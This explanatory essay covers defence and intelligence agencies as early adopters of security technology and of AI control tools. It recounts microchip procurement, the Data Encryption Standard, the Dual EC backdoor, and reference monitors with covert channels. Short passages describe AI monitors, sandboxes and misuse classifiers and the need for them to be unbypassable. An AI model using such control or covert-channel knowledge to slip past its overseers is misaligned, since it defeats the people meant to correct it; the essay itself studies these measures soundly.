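# Military and intelligence buyers as early adopters of AI safety technology

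## Who are the buyers, and what do they buy when they buy AI safety technology?

AI safety technology consists of technical methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Much of it consists of AI control tools, which keep an AI system within set limits or let people detect and correct its behaviour. Defence and intelligence agencies want these tools because an officer who relies on an AI system in a crisis needs to know how it will behave. They pay for research on control tools and buy AI systems that depend on them.

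An early adopter buys a technology before it has a wide market and so influences what suppliers build. US military and intelligence agencies were early adopters during the Cold War, when they were among the first customers for electronic computers, microchips, modern encryption and mathematical methods of checking software.

### The institutions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military and has paid for AI research since the 1960s. In 2018 it announced a campaign of more than $2 billion across some 50 AI programmes, whose aims included robustness and "explainability". Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's information office, estimated in a 2024 interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 70 percent of the agency's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*). He described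 his office's goal as AI "that we can bet our lives on". The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

The armed services and the intelligence agencies buy finished systems and use them. Other offices help move technology from DARPA to these buyers. Turek named two in the Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025. The Chief Digital and AI Office spreads research results within the department, while the Defense Innovation Unit buys from commercial firms, some of which sell products that grew out of DARPA research years earlier. Turek thought the commercial route was sometimes more efficient, because a company with other customers will maintain the product without a special line in the defence budget.

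The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does both jobs too, and advises the public through its National Cyber Security Centre. Such agencies certify products and recommend security practices to people who cannot easily tell whether the advice is meant to protect them or to help the agency spy. In 2023 the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, announced the agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. According to Breaking Defense, he said it would use foreign intelligence and help develop evaluation methods for AI, with the aim of securing national security systems and the defence industry. The centre therefore serves a narrower group than the general public, though some of its work is available to everyone. In May 2025, for example, the NSA published guidance on protecting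 the data that AI systems learn from.

### Five channels of influence

Research funding is the most visible channel, and it can shape a field as well as produce a particular device. Turek said that DARPA sometimes funds a field to create a research community where none exists, or to balance one that industry's needs have pulled in another direction. Purchases, by contrast, reward whoever delivers, including firms that never had a research grant.

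In certification, an agency publishes criteria, evaluators test products against them, and government customers buy from the list of products that passed. The best-known case in computing is the Orange Book, the Defense Department's 1983 criteria for secure computer systems. Standards affect more buyers than certification does, because a supplier that has built its product to a government specification will often sell the same product to everybody else. An agency can also combine channels. The NSA, for instance, offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has a defence contract or handles non-public defence information, which lets it see into its suppliers' networks and influence how they defend them.

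The last channel is legal secrecy, which can influence people even when nobody invokes it. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, invented the transistor in late 1947 with no direct military funding. Its managers still feared that the military would classify the invention and shut it out of civilian markets. Mowery (2011) recounts in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that they gave senior military researchers a private demonstration in June 1948, partly to learn whether the military would insist on classification, but it did not.

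### What one dominant buyer did for the microchip

The integrated circuit, or microchip, puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. It is the clearest quantitative example of what an early buyer can do, and it also shows that some channels work better than others.

Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in 1958. According to Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, he had been assigned to an Army-funded project to stack ceramic wafers, which he considered a dead end. He worked out the alternative while his colleagues were on holiday. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a programme to shrink electronics at the time, but none had backed the design that succeeded.

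The services' purchases succeeded where their research funding had failed. Military users badly needed reliable parts. A 1952 study found that failing vacuum tubes kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. In 1961 Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer for the Air Force in which 587 integrated circuits replaced 8,500 transistors and other components, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, a short history of the first uses of chips in computers. But the early circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the parts they replaced, so few civilian customers had a use for them.

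FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018), drawing on the analyst Anna Slomovic, credits two government decisions with then moving the chip into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the guidance computer of its Apollo spacecraft, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computers used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, and by 1965 the Minuteman program had become the larger customer.

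The economist John Tilton compiled the market figures in 1971, and the shares for the first three years are estimates. "Government" here covers the Defense Department, NASA, the Central Intelligence Agency and two civilian agencies.

| Year | US shipments of integrated circuits ($ million) | Government share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100 |
| 1963 | 16 | 94 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72 |
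| 1966 | 148 | 53 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37 |

Mowery also prints a second series, in which the government's share was 55 percent in 1965. Both series show the share falling from the same starting point, but at different rates.

In a monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer, the buyer can set the terms. The US military used this power to require a "second source" for each circuit, a rival domestic firm that could make an identical part, so that no weapon would depend on a single factory. To comply, firms had to give competitors their designs and enough of their manufacturing knowledge to make the copies match. This spread knowledge through the industry, although the military's purpose was only to secure its supplies.

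Volume also brought down costs. Tilton found that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. Shipments from 1962 to 1968 totaled $828 million, about 207 times the 1962 figure, which is between seven and eight doublings. At Tilton's rates, unit costs would have fallen by roughly 82 to 94 percent over the period. Both figures are probably too low, because prices were falling, so the number of circuits must have grown faster than their dollar value. Civilian manufacturers could then afford chips that only missile and spacecraft builders had been willing to pay for.

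Mowery compares the military's purchases to a prize, since Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit largely with its own money in the hope of winning contracts. The wider semiconductor industry showed the same pattern in 1959, when new firms received 22 percent of federal research contracts but made 63 percent of sales. This is good evidence that purchases can matter at least as much as grants, but weaker evidence that the industry needed the military. Computer makers and telephone companies would probably have wanted integrated circuits eventually, and the microprocessor, the next major advance, came out of work for a Japanese calculator company. Defence buying may have affected when the chip industry emerged and what habits it began with more than whether it emerged.

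The influence did not last, either. By 1978 the government bought 10 percent of integrated circuits, and military chips had fallen behind commercial ones. The Defense Department tried to regain its lead with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which began in 1980 and was planned to last six years and cost a little over $200 million. It ran for ten years, cost nearly $900 million and, in Mowery's judgement, failed to meet its objectives. Some commercial chipmakers, including Intel, stayed out, partly because they feared security restrictions on what they could sell.

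The AI market today looks more like the chip market of 1980 than that of 1962. Kreps points out that private firms have developed the most advanced AI mainly with private money, which leaves the government as "customer rather than sponsor". A defence ministry cannot expect to dictate the design of a general-purpose model with a vast civilian market. It may have more influence over some control tools, because few civilian customers need a monitor that runs on a classified network or a vision system that an enemy is actively trying to deceive. In such niches, the military could still be close to the only buyer.

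### How classification works

Classification legally restricts information to people who have a clearance and a need to know it. The United States has three levels, defined by the harm that disclosure could be expected to cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a given level. Need to know is a separate test, so a person with a Top Secret clearance may see only the Top Secret files that their work requires. Agencies keep separate access lists, or compartments, for the most sensitive intelligence.

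Outside researchers cannot check a classified result, and insiders cannot cite it in public. The government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, including work a contractor does on its behalf. With some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons design, it cannot classify private research done with private money. A company that accepts a defence contract for AI research may therefore be accepting a limit on publication that its competitors do not face.

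Most defence-funded research is unclassified, but unclassified research is not always public. Defence research reports carry a distribution statement specifying who may have them. The most open statement allows unlimited public release; stricter ones restrict a report to government agencies and their contractors, or to the Defense Department alone. *Life Cycle Cost Model for Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (Long, 1984), an Air Force captain's master's thesis, carries the open statement on its first pages. A stamp on a retrospective report about the same chip programme, by the Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), shows that the department's security reviewers cleared it for publication on 27 August 1992. Firms in that programme faced classification, export licensing and contract clauses on publishing technical data, any of which could keep a result out of a journal.

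### The tools

Nakasone offered a compact definition of the field when he announced the NSA's centre. AI security, in the words that DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center* reported, is about "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". The main kinds of AI control tool cover all three:

- Monitors read a system's inputs, outputs and actions, and alert a person or stop the system when something looks wrong.
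- Sandboxes are closed computing environments in which an AI system can run without free access to networks, files or other programs.
- Interpretability methods turn the numerical activity inside a neural network into something people can examine, such as the concepts the network is using.
- Misuse classifiers are models that sort requests and answers, and block those that would help someone do serious harm.
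- Robustness training exposes a system to distorted or hostile inputs so that it still performs correctly when it meets them in use.
- Provenance records document where a model, its training data or an image came from, and who has altered it since.

A defence buyer may receive one of these tools as a research result, a separate product or a built-in part of a larger system. It may also pay for tools that are released to everyone. Turek gave the example of a DARPA programme on defences against deceptive inputs. Its researchers, who worked partly with Google, released open-source tools, and the Pentagon's AI office received the same tools to adapt for military use.

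Whether that example is typical depends on three things. The first is whether defence buyers change which control tools get built or mostly pay for work that AI companies would have done anyway. A military customer has good reason to want robustness against an enemy's tricks, and much less reason to want a classifier that refuses questions about weapons. The second is openness, since a tool that only cleared people can inspect does little for the safety of the AI systems that everyone else uses. The microchip spread because its main buyer forced suppliers to share what they knew, but two decades later the same buyer was restricting its chip technology. The third is dual use, which means that a technology can serve both civilian and military ends, or both protection and harm. A method that makes an AI system follow its operator's instructions more reliably will do so whether the operator runs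 a hospital or a missile battery.

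## How did intelligence agencies shape civilian cryptography?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It has always been dual-use, because the same cipher can protect a bank's payments and a foreign army's orders. The NSA both protects US communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it has mixed motives whenever civilians ask for its help with encryption. US civilian officials asked in the early 1970s, and people still argue about the help they received.

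The officials worked at the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the civilian side of the federal government. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective on the project, encryption was then largely a military and intelligence matter, and few people in business or universities knew much about it. But businesses had begun to need it. Coppersmith (1994) recalls in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorised a withdrawal, and replay it until the machine was empty.

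### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards invited the public to submit encryption algorithms. It wanted an algorithm it could publish in full, so that security would depend only on keeping the key secret. It asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates. The first call produced nothing usable, but IBM submitted a design after a second call in August 1974.

The NSA started work on an algorithm when the first call for submissions failed, but it never entered a cipher of its own. "We felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust", an agency official named George explained in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). After learning what IBM was doing, the agency gave IBM's team leader, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance and brought him in to work with its staff.

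NSA officials disagreed about whether to help at all. Some argued that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading foreign ones. Once the agency had decided to take part, officials discussed how to limit the damage to its codebreaking. A single influential standard might help the codebreakers by driving out rival ciphers, which would leave them fewer to deal with.

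The Bureau published IBM's design in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and scrambles them in 16 rounds. Each round combines one half with some of the key bits using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes, rearranges the output, and XORs that with the other half.

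Each S-box is a table that turns six bits into four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, an attacker could write the cipher as a set of linear equations and solve for the key. Anyone who wanted to hide a weakness in DES would therefore have had good reason to put it in the S-boxes.

Critics focused on the S-boxes, which IBM had changed during the NSA's review. Tuchman told a public workshop that he had changed them to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. IBM would not publish all of its design rules. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM told critics who pressed the point that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss this publicly. Some critics suspected a backdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages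 encrypted with DES. Others objected that the key was too short.

### The attack that IBM kept secret

The suspicion about the S-boxes turned out to be wrong. In 1990 two researchers at the Weizmann Institute published a new attack called differential cryptanalysis, and DES resisted it remarkably well.

The method works on pairs of messages. An attacker who tries to follow a single message through DES soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Following the difference between two messages avoids the problem. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the two messages' inputs at some S-box, and that *k* stands for the key bits DES adds there. Then

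(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

where ⊕ means XOR. The key has dropped out, so an attacker who knows the difference going into an S-box does not need to know the key.

The output difference is uncertain, but some values are more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example from the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs differ in the pattern 110100. Only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur for those pairs, and one of them, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32. An attacker combines likely steps like this into a path through the cipher, gets the victim's machine to encrypt a great many pairs of messages with the right starting difference, and looks for pairs that produce the predicted output difference. The attacker can use those pairs to work out bits of the key.

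*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) describes an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. For any version with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real DES has, the attack took less work than trying every key.

Coppersmith, who had helped to design the S-boxes, explained this four years later. The IBM team had known about the method by 1974, calling it the "T attack", and had chosen the S-boxes to defeat it. One of its rules was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each S-box on an attacker's path cuts the chance of success to a quarter or less. Other rules forced any path through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. The best attack must follow its path for 12 rounds, through about 19 S-boxes, so its chance of success is at most about one in 275 billion.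 This limit is rough because it treats the S-boxes as independent. Biham and Shamir later estimated that an attack on full DES would need about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, more than a million gigabytes, all encrypted on the victim's machine.

IBM had kept its design rules for DES secret for 16 years because, after discussions with the NSA, it concluded that publishing them would reveal differential cryptanalysis. The attack worked against many ciphers, and disclosing it would have reduced the United States' lead in codebreaking. Secrecy made sense for an intelligence agency, but it left designers elsewhere building ciphers that a few people in the United States already knew how to attack. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed one such cipher, FEAL, in the 1980s. Bert den Boer broke a four-round version in 1988 using some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis,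 and Sean Murphy broke an eight-round version in 1990.

It is less clear how much of the protection came from the NSA. Tuchman insisted that IBM had developed the algorithm itself. Alan Konheim, a colleague on the project, remembered sending the S-boxes to Washington and getting different ones back. The Senate committee found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. But its published report was a four-page summary of a classified study, so outsiders could not test the finding until Biham and Shamir gave them a way to do so.

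### What eight bits were worth

The critics had a better case about the key length. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), which draws on a declassified internal history, reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56.

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. In a brute-force attack, the attacker tries these values one by one and, on average, finds the right key after trying half of them.

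At the Bureau's first workshop on DES, in August 1976, its officials said that a brute-force attack using their existing machinery would take 17,000 years. That is about 134,000 keys a second. Most participants thought that a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine would need only a day.

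In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, settled the matter by building one. Its machine was an ordinary personal computer attached to a large array of custom chips, and the whole project cost less than $250,000. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours. EFF gave its speed as more than 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus, whose website carries an account of the machine, gives more than 92 billion. At about 90 billion, the arithmetic looks like this:

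| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 52 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, because the machine could have tried only about a quarter of the keys in that time. Six months later, the machine worked with nearly 100,000 personal computers over the internet to find another DES key. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, they were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found it, after 22 hours and 15 minutes.

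Adding eight bits to a key multiplies the number of possible keys by 256. If the cost of searching them halves about every two years, which is only a rule of thumb, eight more bits protect a cipher for about 16 more years. A 48-bit standard would then have been as exposed in 1982 as 56-bit DES was in 1998, and a 64-bit standard would have lasted until about 2014.

### Did the NSA strengthen DES or weaken it?

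The evidence suggests that the NSA both strengthened and weakened the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The S-boxes blocked a shortcut that would have helped any skilled attacker. But the shorter key left 256 times fewer keys to try than IBM's original 64-bit key. A cipher of this kind suits an agency with a very large budget, because the agency can afford the computers needed to try every key and most other skilled attackers can't.

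Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, has more or less confirmed this. In 1979 he said publicly that the charge of tampering to weaken the standard was "totally false". Decades later he told Stanford Magazine that the aim had been to protect individuals and companies against competitors and anyone else except "a country with a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes". The magazine calls his 1979 statement misleading, if not incorrect.

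Some evidence favors the NSA. The Senate committee reported as early as 1978 that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", so the public knew that it had influenced the key size, though not that it had wanted 48 bits. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for five to ten years. The NSA also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have been reckless if the agency had thought other countries could break it. It is not publicly known whether the NSA itself could search all the keys in the 1970s.

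The worse failure came later, when DES proved hard to replace, as critics had warned. The NSA proposed a stronger algorithm in 1987, but banks had already spent heavily on DES and asked to keep it. By the late 1990s, DES was in 466 American encryption products and 281 foreign ones. According to EFF, US officials were still claiming that governments could not read DES messages, or that reading just one would take months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars. EFF published the design of its DES-cracking machine in a paper book because putting the same pages on the internet might have been a crime under export limits.

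Without the NSA planning it, a research field also grew up around DES, because it gave academics a government-approved cipher with a public design to attack. Much of the open literature on cryptography in the 1970s and 1980s was about DES. George said that after DES, the NSA no longer had a monopoly on cryptography.

### An open contest for the replacement

The second time, NIST instead held a public competition, which it opened in 1997, for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with keys of up to 256 bits. Of the 21 submissions, 15 met NIST's criteria, and in August 1999 it chose five finalists. Competing teams attacked one another's designs and published what they found. In 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it a federal standard the following year.

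The NSA reviewed the AES finalists, but it had far less opportunity to act without explanation. The designers had to justify their choices in public, and their most motivated critics were the rivals who had lost. While the contest was still running, NIST wrote that this openness "virtually precludes suspicion of secret trap doors". In 2003 the US government approved AES for classified information, up to Top Secret with the longer keys. A national security buyer had adopted a civilian standard, designed by two Belgians, after the kind of public scrutiny the NSA had once tried to avoid.

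NIST used a good process for one standard but not for the others, and within five years it had approved an algorithm from the NSA that almost certainly contained a backdoor.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers. A computer gathers a little true randomness, for instance from the timing of physical events, and uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. Some become secret keys, while others, called nonces, are sent unencrypted, so the stream has to be unpredictable even to someone who has seen part of it.

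Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a generator of this kind. It relies on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives a new point, *sP*, which is easy to compute. But if the curve is large enough, no publicly known method can feasibly find *s* from *P* and *sP* on an ordinary computer.

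The standard fixed two points on the curve, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*, its internal state, and repeats two steps:

1. It computes the point *sQ*, takes its first coordinate, which is 32 bytes long, drops two of the bytes and outputs the other 30.
2. It computes the point *sP* and takes its first coordinate as the new value of *s*.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, set out how that person can predict the generator from a single output:

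1. They see 30 bytes and try every possible value of the missing two, which gives 65,536 candidates for the point *sQ*.
2. They multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.
3. The first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next internal state. With that, they can compute every later output, and a little more of the stream shows them which candidate was right.

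The backdoor is therefore a relation between two published numbers, *P* and *Q*. Only someone who knows *d* can exploit it, and finding *d* from *P* and *Q* would mean solving the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends. For an intelligence agency, this is much more attractive than a short key, which anyone with enough money can break.

### How it became a standard

In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen pieced together how the Dual EC algorithm spread, partly from documents that NIST had to release under freedom of information law. They are cryptographers and harsh critics of the NSA, but much of their evidence comes from NIST's own emails.

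No document published at the time appears to have named the NSA as the source of Dual EC. Don Johnson, a private-sector cryptographer, presented it at a NIST workshop in 2004, and the eventual standard listed two NIST employees as its authors. One of them, John Kelsey, asked Johnson in October 2004 where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was "in essence" the public key for some random private key, which meant that somebody might well know the private key, *d*. He added that the designers could have generated *Q* in a way that made this unlikely, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

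The algorithm also had obvious flaws. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that its output was measurably biased. Two Dutch researchers improved on his attack in May. NIST still approved the algorithm in June, as one of four generators. Outputting far fewer bits at each step would have reduced the bias and closed the backdoor.

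The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had adopted Dual EC earlier. In 2003 its committee had made substantial progress on a random-number standard that did not include the algorithm. The United States objected to the entire document and attached a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC, with the same *P* and *Q*. In 2005 ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible backdoor in a short conference talk. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* notes that others had spotted it earlier without drawing public attention. NIST declined to withdraw the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number. This was an odd place to put the burden of proof, since NIST could have avoided the question by generating a new *Q* with a method that anyone could check.

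Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC, because it was slow and suspect. In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in RSA's BSAFE library, which other companies built into their products. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator into its products. NIST withdrew the algorithm in 2014. In 2015, Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's director of research, wrote that the agency's failure to stop supporting the generator after the 2007 talk was "regrettable", but he did not say that the agency had planted a backdoor.

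Bernstein and colleagues treat the backdoor as established. The proof is incomplete because the NSA has never published *d* or admitted to having it. But nobody has offered a convincing innocent explanation for the refusal to generate *Q* openly, the leaked memos and the reported payment for a product that was worse than its competitors. There was real evidence that the NSA had made DES safer, but there is nothing comparable for Dual EC.

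### Someone changes the lock

What happened to Juniper Networks is the best evidence against the argument that such backdoors do little harm so long as only a responsible agency has the key.

Juniper sells equipment that companies and governments use to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the internet. In 2008 it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software on some of these devices, with its own value of *Q* in place of the NSA's. In 2013 it assured customers that this was safe because a second, conventional generator processed Dual EC's output before anyone could see it.

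Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Both stages used the same variable as a counter, and Dual EC left it at its final value, so the second stage was skipped and the devices sent raw Dual EC output over the network. The same 2008 release lengthened the devices' unencrypted nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to exploit the backdoor, so the shorter nonces would have protected users. It is not known whether either change was accidental.

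In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's code and replaced its *Q*. Changing a few constants was enough, so the intruder didn't need to touch the encryption code itself. Juniper found the change and announced it in December 2015. By then, whoever had chosen the new *Q* could have been reading customers' VPN traffic for about three years. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that this was possible by putting their own *Q* into a real device and decrypting a single VPN connection without observing any other traffic.

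Researchers could not tell whether anyone had ever known *d*, the secret number for Juniper's original *Q*. Either way, the design had a place for a master key, and someone unauthorised put in their own. Even an agency that guards its secret number perfectly cannot stop this, because the weak point is in other people's products.

### Simon, Speck and the price of distrust

Dual EC later hurt the NSA's efforts to promote ciphers that may have been perfectly good. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors and radio tags. It then proposed them to ISO as an international standard.

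Delegates from several countries, including US allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, opposed the proposal. They complained that the NSA would not fully explain its design choices, and some said they did not trust it after the Snowden disclosures. The agency dropped the weakest versions, with the shortest keys and blocks, but ISO still abandoned the proposal in 2018. Another ISO committee standardised both ciphers for radio tags later that year.

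No one had published a practical attack on the full ciphers, but the critics objected that the NSA might know of one that they did not. They could not rule this out because, in the case of DES, the agency and IBM had kept differential cryptanalysis secret for 16 years. The NSA's superior knowledge, which had been the reason to ask for its help in the 1970s, had become a reason to refuse it by 2018.

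### Post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographic standards are undergoing their largest change since AES because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that let two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ discovered these methods in secret before academics published them in the 1970s. Spies can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it if a quantum computer that can break it is built, so the new standards have to be in use well before then.

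NIST used an open contest again. It called for proposals in 2016 and accepted 69 of the 82 it received into the first round. Public attacks then eliminated candidates, some of them very late. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke one version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, with a weekend's computing on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which had survived three rounds, in about an hour on a single processor core. These attacks reflected well on the process because they came before anyone had made either scheme a standard.

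In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. In March 2025 it chose HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

Adoption of post-quantum cryptography is well advanced in some places and has barely begun in others. Key agreement went first because browser makers and large web companies could switch it on with a software update. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's websites, used post-quantum key agreement. Signatures are harder to replace because the new ones are larger and every link in a certificate chain has to change. The NSA requires new equipment for US national security systems to support the new algorithms from January 2027, with some exceptions,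 so suppliers spent 2026 preparing. NIST's 2024 draft timetable would phase out the older public-key methods by 2035, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also set 2035 as its deadline for completing the move.

The open contest did not end suspicion of the NSA. Bernstein, who had submitted designs of his own, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA over the project. Agencies also disagree about hybrids, which combine a new method with an old one so that an attacker would have to break both. The French and German security agencies recommend them in case the new methods have a flaw that nobody has found yet. The NSA does not require them for national security systems, saying that it has confidence in the new algorithms and that hybrids add complexity. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but it would probably have been less controversial coming from another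 agency.

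## How did defence buyers shape formal methods and computer security?

Encryption protects a message travelling between computers, but it does much less once a computer has decrypted the message and holds it in memory next to other people's work. This became a military problem in the 1960s, when time-sharing let dozens of people at separate terminals use one machine at once. Earlier computers ran one job at a time, and an agency with secrets could lock the whole installation in a vault.

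The US Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to plan those missions on the computer that uncleared staff used for everything else. This required multilevel security, the ability to handle data of several classification levels on one system without leaks between them.

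*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of a panel that the Air Force had asked for a plan. The panel found that no commercial system could securely handle several classification levels at once, because designers had guarded against accidents but not attacks. A malicious user with a legitimate account could write a program that took over the operating system. "Tiger teams", groups assigned to break into systems, had succeeded every time. The panel argued that even a failed attempt would have been weak evidence of security, since the team might not have been good enough. In the meantime, the Air Force bought a separate computer for each level or cleared every user for the highest level on the machine. The panel estimated that this inefficiency cost $100 million a year.

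The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely. One commercial operating system the panel examined had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. The panel therefore proposed putting the security functions into a "security kernel" underneath the rest of the operating system. A demonstration kernel that the Air Force commissioned from MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, had only about 1,000 instructions. A sandbox for an AI system has much the same requirements, since the AI must be unable to alter or bypass it.

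### No reading up, no writing down

A kernel can only enforce security if someone has defined it. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied the standard definition at MITRE between 1972 and 1976, with Air Force money. Their model has subjects (users, and the programs running for them) and objects (such as files). Each has a level *L*, and the levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Leaving aside compartments and need to know, the model has two rules:

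- **No reading up.** A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if *L*(*s*) ≥ *L*(*o*).
- **No writing down.** A subject that can read object *a* while writing to object *b* must satisfy *L*(*b*) ≥ *L*(*a*).

The ban on reading up copies the rule for paper documents. The ban on writing down guards against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing something else. Suppose the Airlift Command keeps a Secret flight plan and an Unclassified cargo list on one computer. A planner with a Secret clearance runs a program that sorts flight times, not knowing that someone has hidden extra instructions in it.

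1. The program runs with the planner's clearance and opens the flight plan. This is allowed, because both are Secret.
2. It tries to copy the flight plan into the cargo list.
3. If the copying succeeds, an uncleared clerk opens the cargo list and reads the plan. This does not count as reading up, because the file still has its Unclassified label.

The ban on writing down stops the program at step 2. The approach was attractive because nobody had to inspect the program or trust its author. Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts in a secure state, as they defined it, stays secure if every change obeys the rules. By 1979 Roger Schell, the officer who had commissioned the Anderson panel, was telling an Air Force audience that such a kernel design was "penetration-proof".

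*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of the field, shows that some programs in real systems could not work under the strict rules. A program that manages a shared printer, for example, has to read Top Secret files, so the rules would never let it send an Unclassified page to an Unclassified print queue. Designers had to exempt such "trusted subjects" from the ban on writing to lower classification levels, then show separately that each one deserved the exemption.

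Developers also had to deal with covert channels, ways of passing information that the model does not cover. Most systems stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to Top Secret data can therefore open an Unclassified file to signal 1 and leave it closed to signal 0. An uncleared program reads the signal by repeatedly trying to write to the file and noting when the system refuses. Neither program breaks the model's rules against reading up or writing down. At ten signals a second, a page of 2,000 characters would leak in just under half an hour. Developers found that they could slow these channels but not remove them all without crippling the machine for honest users.

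### What a bank needed

The rules also let a program working at the Confidential level write to a Top Secret file that it cannot read, which looks odd outside an intelligence agency. Writing to the file reveals nothing, but it could ruin the file.
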